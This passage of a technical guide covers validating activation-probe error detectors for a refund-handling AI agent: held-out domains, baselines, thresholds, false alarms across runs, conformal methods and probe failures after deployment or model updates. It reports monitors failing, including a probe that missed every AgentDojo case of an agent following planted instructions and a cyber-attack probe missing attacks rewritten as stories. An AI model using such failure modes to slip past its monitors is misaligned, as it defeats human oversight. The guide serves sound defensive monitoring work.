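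The shop should label a random sample of requests. If it labels only the ones that look suspicious, it will overestimate the base rate.

### Hold out whole domains

If the shop also trains or adjusts a detector on its own data, it has to keep some of that data for testing. Choosing the test rows at random is risky because two attempts at the same request share a customer, an order and most of their text. A detector trained on one attempt may be able to score the other just by recognising the request.

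Testing a classifier on data from the same pool as its training data can be misleading. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) trained a classifier to diagnose pneumonia in children from properties of X-ray files, such as file size and compression settings, without using the images. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 when the training and test files came from the same pool, but 0.496 on the dataset's official test set, which is no better than guessing.

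*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, concludes that the right way to split data between training and testing depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If only the customers of a shop's agent will be new after deployment, it is enough to keep all attempts at the same request on one side of the split. If the shop plans to extend the agent to electronics, it should leave every electronics request out of the training data and test on those. The shop also has to avoid using the test data for smaller decisions, such as which layer the detector reads.

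### Compare it with other detectors

The transferred probe needs three comparisons on the same test outputs.

If a token-probability baseline does as well as the probe, a team can use the baseline and avoid reading hidden states.

A text-only classifier shows how much of the probe's score can be matched using only visible features, such as the length of the agent's output or the type of product. The probe that Subhnil and colleagues trained on final answers only slightly outperformed such a classifier. They decided in advance how large a lead to require, and the shop should do the same, because it is tempting to accept any lead after seeing the results.

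The last comparison is between the trivia probe and a detector trained on refunds. If the refund detector does much better, training on refunds is worthwhile. If it does equally badly, more labels might help, but the hidden states may not contain enough information to detect errors.

### Test for shortcuts

To check whether a detector relies on output length, a team can group the model's outputs by length and compute AUROC within each group.

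*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives an example of checking whether a detector relies only on output length. The base rate was 45% among the shortest quarter of outputs and 70% among the longest, so length alone was informative. But the detector's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 within every quarter, which means it wasn't relying on length alone. In the longest tenth, AUROC dropped to 0.865, with a margin of error of 0.080. The detector might do worse on very long outputs, but that tenth contained only 31 outputs, too few to be sure.

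The shop can handle format the same way, by computing AUROC separately for each tool, language and type of request. Otherwise, a detector could score well just by recognising the riskiest tool.

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska and colleagues propose guidelines for researchers that overlap with these steps. They start by asking for a rigorous definition of a hallucination, and then make five recommendations:

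1. Compare the detector with naïve classifiers that use only features of the training set, such as the type of task.
2. Compare it with simple linear probes.
3. Train or tune it on one dataset and test it on another.
4. Check that its scores respect logic. If "Paris is in France" gets a low error score, "Paris is not in France" should get a high one.
5. Try to mark which part of the answer is wrong.

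The third recommendation also applies to detectors that need no training, because they often have settings to tune. For example, ReDeEP's AUROC on the Dolly dataset was 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

These guidelines are mainly for testing whether a detector works in general. A detector could pass all five and still fail on refunds, so the shop's own test matters more. The logic check is hard to apply to a tool call. The shop could change one argument to a wrong value and see whether the error score rises. This is only a sanity check, because Ribeiro and colleagues' code detectors were much better at recognising planted bugs than models' real failures.

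### Reset the threshold on target data

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a small reading-comprehension model on SQuAD's Wikipedia questions, then tested it on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions, half from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets. The system could decline to answer when its confidence was low, which is called *selective prediction*. They measured how many questions it could answer while getting 80% of its answers right.

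| Source of the confidence score | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| Model's probability for its answer | 48.2% |
| Separate error detector, trained on SQuAD | 53.7% |
| Separate error detector, trained on SQuAD and a third dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% |

The model's own probabilities did worst because the same probability corresponded to different accuracy on different datasets. When the model gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time elsewhere. With a single threshold, the system therefore answered too many unfamiliar questions. The probabilities worked well when all the questions came from one dataset, so mixing datasets caused the problem. A team whose agent handles several kinds of request may need a separate threshold for each kind.

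Training on a third dataset helped even though the test questions came from a different one, but the gain was only 2.4 percentage points. It was larger when the two datasets used similar passages. Some of the system's apparent mistakes were labelling errors. For one pair of datasets, Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident answers that had been marked wrong, and 62% were valid alternatives or almost identical to the reference answer.

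More recent detectors also need new thresholds when the task changes. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) set thresholds for 19 detectors to catch a target share of errors, then measured how far the share caught on TriviaQA was from that target. For SAPLMA on Llama 3 8B, the average gap was 0.046 when the threshold came from other trivia questions and 0.142 when it came from GSM8K. With a gap of 0.142, a team aiming to catch 80% of errors might catch 66% or 94%. The gap grew from 0.035 to 0.255 for a detector that asks the model whether its answer is true, but only from 0.035 to 0.073 for semantic entropy. Moving thresholds from trivia to GSM8K gave similar results.

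### Work out the precision

Even a threshold that transfers perfectly can produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare in the target domain. Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of correct outputs. This is what happens with 1,000 outputs:

| | 40% of outputs wrong | 5% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 400 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs flagged | 320 | 40 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 60 | 95 |
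| Precision | 320 / 380 = 84% | 40 / 135 = 30% |

In general, if b is the base rate, r is the share of errors caught and f is the share of correct outputs flagged,

precision = b · r / (b · r + (1 − b) · f)

A detector with 30% precision can still be useful if a review takes little effort and an error does a lot of harm. It would be a bad basis for automatically cancelling refunds, since seven in ten cancellations would be mistakes.

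A slower second check can raise precision. Suppose a larger model reviews the 135 flagged outputs, confirms 90% of the errors and clears 90% of the correct outputs. That leaves 36 errors and 9 or 10 false alarms, a precision of 79%, but the two checks together catch only 72% of the original errors. This assumes the larger model is as accurate on flagged outputs as on others. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which used probes to flag high-stakes conversations, found that probes followed by a language model consistently did better than probes alone.

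### Count false alarms over a whole run

An agent that makes 200 calls gives a detector 200 chances to raise a false alarm. If each correct call has a 1% chance of triggering one and the alarms are independent, the share of clean runs with at least one alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87

To reduce this to 5%, the detector could raise only about one false alarm in every 3,900 correct calls.

Alarms within a run usually aren't independent, because the calls share a customer, a prompt and a growing transcript. Gao (2026) shows in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if each of n calls has a false-alarm rate of p, the share of clean runs flagged is between p and the smaller of np and 1. In this example, with 200 calls per run and a 1% false-alarm rate, the share could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. Clean runs average two false alarms each, but all the alarms could fall in the same 1% of runs, with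 an alarm on every call. If they come in separate bursts of ten, about 18% of clean runs contain at least one burst. If every clean run has exactly two false alarms, the detector flags every run.

The shop can set the threshold using whole runs, so it doesn't have to guess how the scores of different calls depend on each other. It takes the highest error score in each clean run and chooses a threshold that only 5% of these scores exceed.

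Gao applied a similar method to AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain planted instructions and the monitor predicts whether the agent will follow them. Ten attempts at the same task counted as one case. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. But at a threshold meant to flag safe attempts in at most 5% of cases, it raised no alarms and missed all 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. Three other monitors had thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases, but their rates on the test data were 18.7% to 20.0%. A threshold can therefore fail on new tasks even when they come from the same benchmark and use the same agent as the calibration tasks.

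### How many labelled errors are enough?

Suppose a detector catches all 30 errors in a test. It may still miss some errors in use. If its true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches n independent errors in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a detector catches all 30 errors it is tested on, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. That upper limit falls to about 3% with 100 errors and 1% with 300. If 5% of the agent's refunds are wrong, the shop has to label about 6,000 refunds to find 300 errors.

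Most detectors miss some errors, which makes the estimate of their catch rate less certain. If a detector catches 40 of 50 errors, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The errors must also be independent, so ten wrong refunds caused by the same misread policy should count as closer to one error than to ten.

The same calculation limits how strict a false-alarm target can be. To be 95% confident that a threshold flags at most 5% of clean runs, the shop needs at least 59 independent clean runs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A 10% target requires at least 29. One of Gao's experiments, on agents using a website, had only 23 independent groups of clean runs for calibration. Gao set no threshold because none could meet either target with that confidence.

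### What conformal methods guarantee

*Conformal* methods use labelled data to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, and they work with any detector's scores. Suppose the shop has 99 wrong refunds and wants to miss at most 10% of future ones. It sets the threshold at the tenth lowest of their error scores and flags every refund that scores at or above it.

The guarantee assumes that the next wrong refund is *exchangeable* with the 99, meaning that all orderings of the 100 scores are equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It falls below the threshold only if it has one of the ten lowest, so the detector has at most a 10% chance of missing the refund.

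This guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. A detector that assigns random scores also meets it, by flagging about 90% of all refunds. The 10% is also an average over the calibration samples the shop might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can give a worse threshold.

Wrong trivia answers aren't exchangeable with wrong refunds. If wrong refunds tend to get lower error scores, a threshold set on trivia will miss more than 10% of them, and a larger trivia sample won't help. Exchangeability can also fail when the tasks stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) considers cases where a change in the inference setup alters how the scores arise.

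*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested methods that remove doubtful claims from a response until the rest meets a target for factuality. When the methods were calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and tested on answers by Qwen3-4B, factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. Some scoring methods still met the target, but they were then much less useful.

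Losing the guarantee doesn't always mean poor results. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that when the researchers changed the language or the dataset, its method stayed better calibrated than other methods that need only one answer. But they only swapped similar datasets, replacing one mathematics set with another or one question-answering set with another.

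Other methods try to restore the guarantee by modelling the change. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate which subpopulation each input belongs to, so that it can adapt when the mixture changes. On hallucination detection, both this method and ordinary conformal thresholds caught roughly the target share of errors on average, but the ordinary thresholds' results varied more between mixtures. The guarantee requires the classifier to meet a specific accuracy condition, and it probably wouldn't cover kinds of request missing from the calibration data.

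### What changed when probes went into production

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google DeepMind to deploy probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, but real prompts can contain whole code repositories. Detectors of wrong answers could also face this kind of shift between training and deployment.

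| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The linear probe failed because a harmful request of a few dozen tokens hardly affects an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Training on long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much. Taking the highest score over short windows worked almost as well without long training prompts. An error detector that averages over an agent's transcript could have the same problem when the transcript is long, so the shop should test the detector on runs as long as any it expects in deployment.

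Kramár and colleagues also took their training and test traffic from different Google products. They gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack when choosing thresholds, because real attacks are very rare. When they sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. The probe they selected still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

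Moving a probe from research code to a live server can also break it, even if the data stays the same. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), which presents a software library for running probes on live models, describes two ways this can happen in vLLM, a widely used serving engine. For Llama-type models, each layer in vLLM returns two sets of numbers, and the hidden state is their sum. Code that reads only the first set gives the probe a kind of input it has never seen. vLLM also processes tokens from many users together, so the code has to match each token to its request at every step, or it may assign one user's score to another. A team can catch both faults by sending the same requests through both systems and comparing the hidden states.

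Small numerical differences will remain, since servers vary the number of requests they process at once and may store numbers less precisely. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested sentiment and spam probes and found that these differences changed only 0.076% of verdicts made at the end of the prompt. During generation, up to 2.8% changed, mostly because rounding led the model to choose a different word, which altered the text that followed. Among outputs whose text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed. AUROC hardly changed, so the shop should compare individual verdicts as well as overall scores.

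### Repeat the tests after every change

A probe depends on the hidden states of one version of one model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four safety-related properties, such as harmful requests and personal data, in two models. Duan then updated the models without changing the probes. Storing the weights with fewer bits lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%.

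The damage also depended on the probe. Across all updates, 57% of the tests on personal-data probes showed a drop of this size, compared with 8% for probes that predict refusals. A shop can't assume that its error detector will still work after fine-tuning just because another probe did.

In the repair experiment, Duan first tried realigning the updated model's activations with the original's, which needs no labels. This fixed all 111 cases that needed repair, so none required retraining. These were updates to the same model, though, and replacing it with a different one is a bigger change. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) addresses that change by describing hidden states relative to a set of reference examples. Even within one model, this raised AUROC from 0.630 to 0.753 for probes trained on MATH and applied to GSM8K.

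Prompts can also affect how well a detector works. Bakman and colleagues found that typing errors had little effect on most detectors and that earlier conversation usually did no harm, but that telling the model to be confident and avoid hesitation made many detectors worse. A team that adds such an instruction to its agent's prompt should run the tests again. It should also rerun them after adding a tool, because a new tool brings new kinds of error and may change the base rate.

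### Decide whether to use it

Before looking at the results, the shop should write down what it needs, for example that the detector catches at least 80% of wrong refunds and flags at most 10% of clean requests. The decision then depends on the held-out target data:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The detector meets the requirement at its old threshold and clearly beats the token-probability baseline | Use it as is |
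| It fails at the old threshold but meets the requirement at a new one and beats the baseline | Recalibrate |
| No threshold works, but a detector trained on target data meets the requirement | Retrain |
| No detector meets the requirement, or there are too few labelled errors to tell | Do not deploy |

Suppose the trivia probe catches 30% of wrong refunds at its old threshold and flags 1% of clean requests. If a lower threshold catches 85% of wrong refunds and flags 9% of clean requests, recalibration is enough. If the probe catches only 50% when it flags 10% of clean requests, it needs retraining, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores. It also needs retraining if it tends to rank correct refunds as more likely to be wrong than the ones that are. A few hundred labelled refunds may be enough to train a new probe, judging by Srey and colleagues' results on biographies.

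The shop should choose the new threshold on one set of requests and confirm it on another. It should also judge the detector by the low end of the margin of error. A detector that catches 40 of 50 wrong refunds appears to meet the 80% requirement, but its true rate could be as low as 67%. If the token-probability baseline meets the requirement as well as the probe does, the shop should use the baseline because it has fewer parts that can break.

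If nothing meets the requirement, the shop can still limit the damage without a detector, for example by having a person approve every refund above $100.
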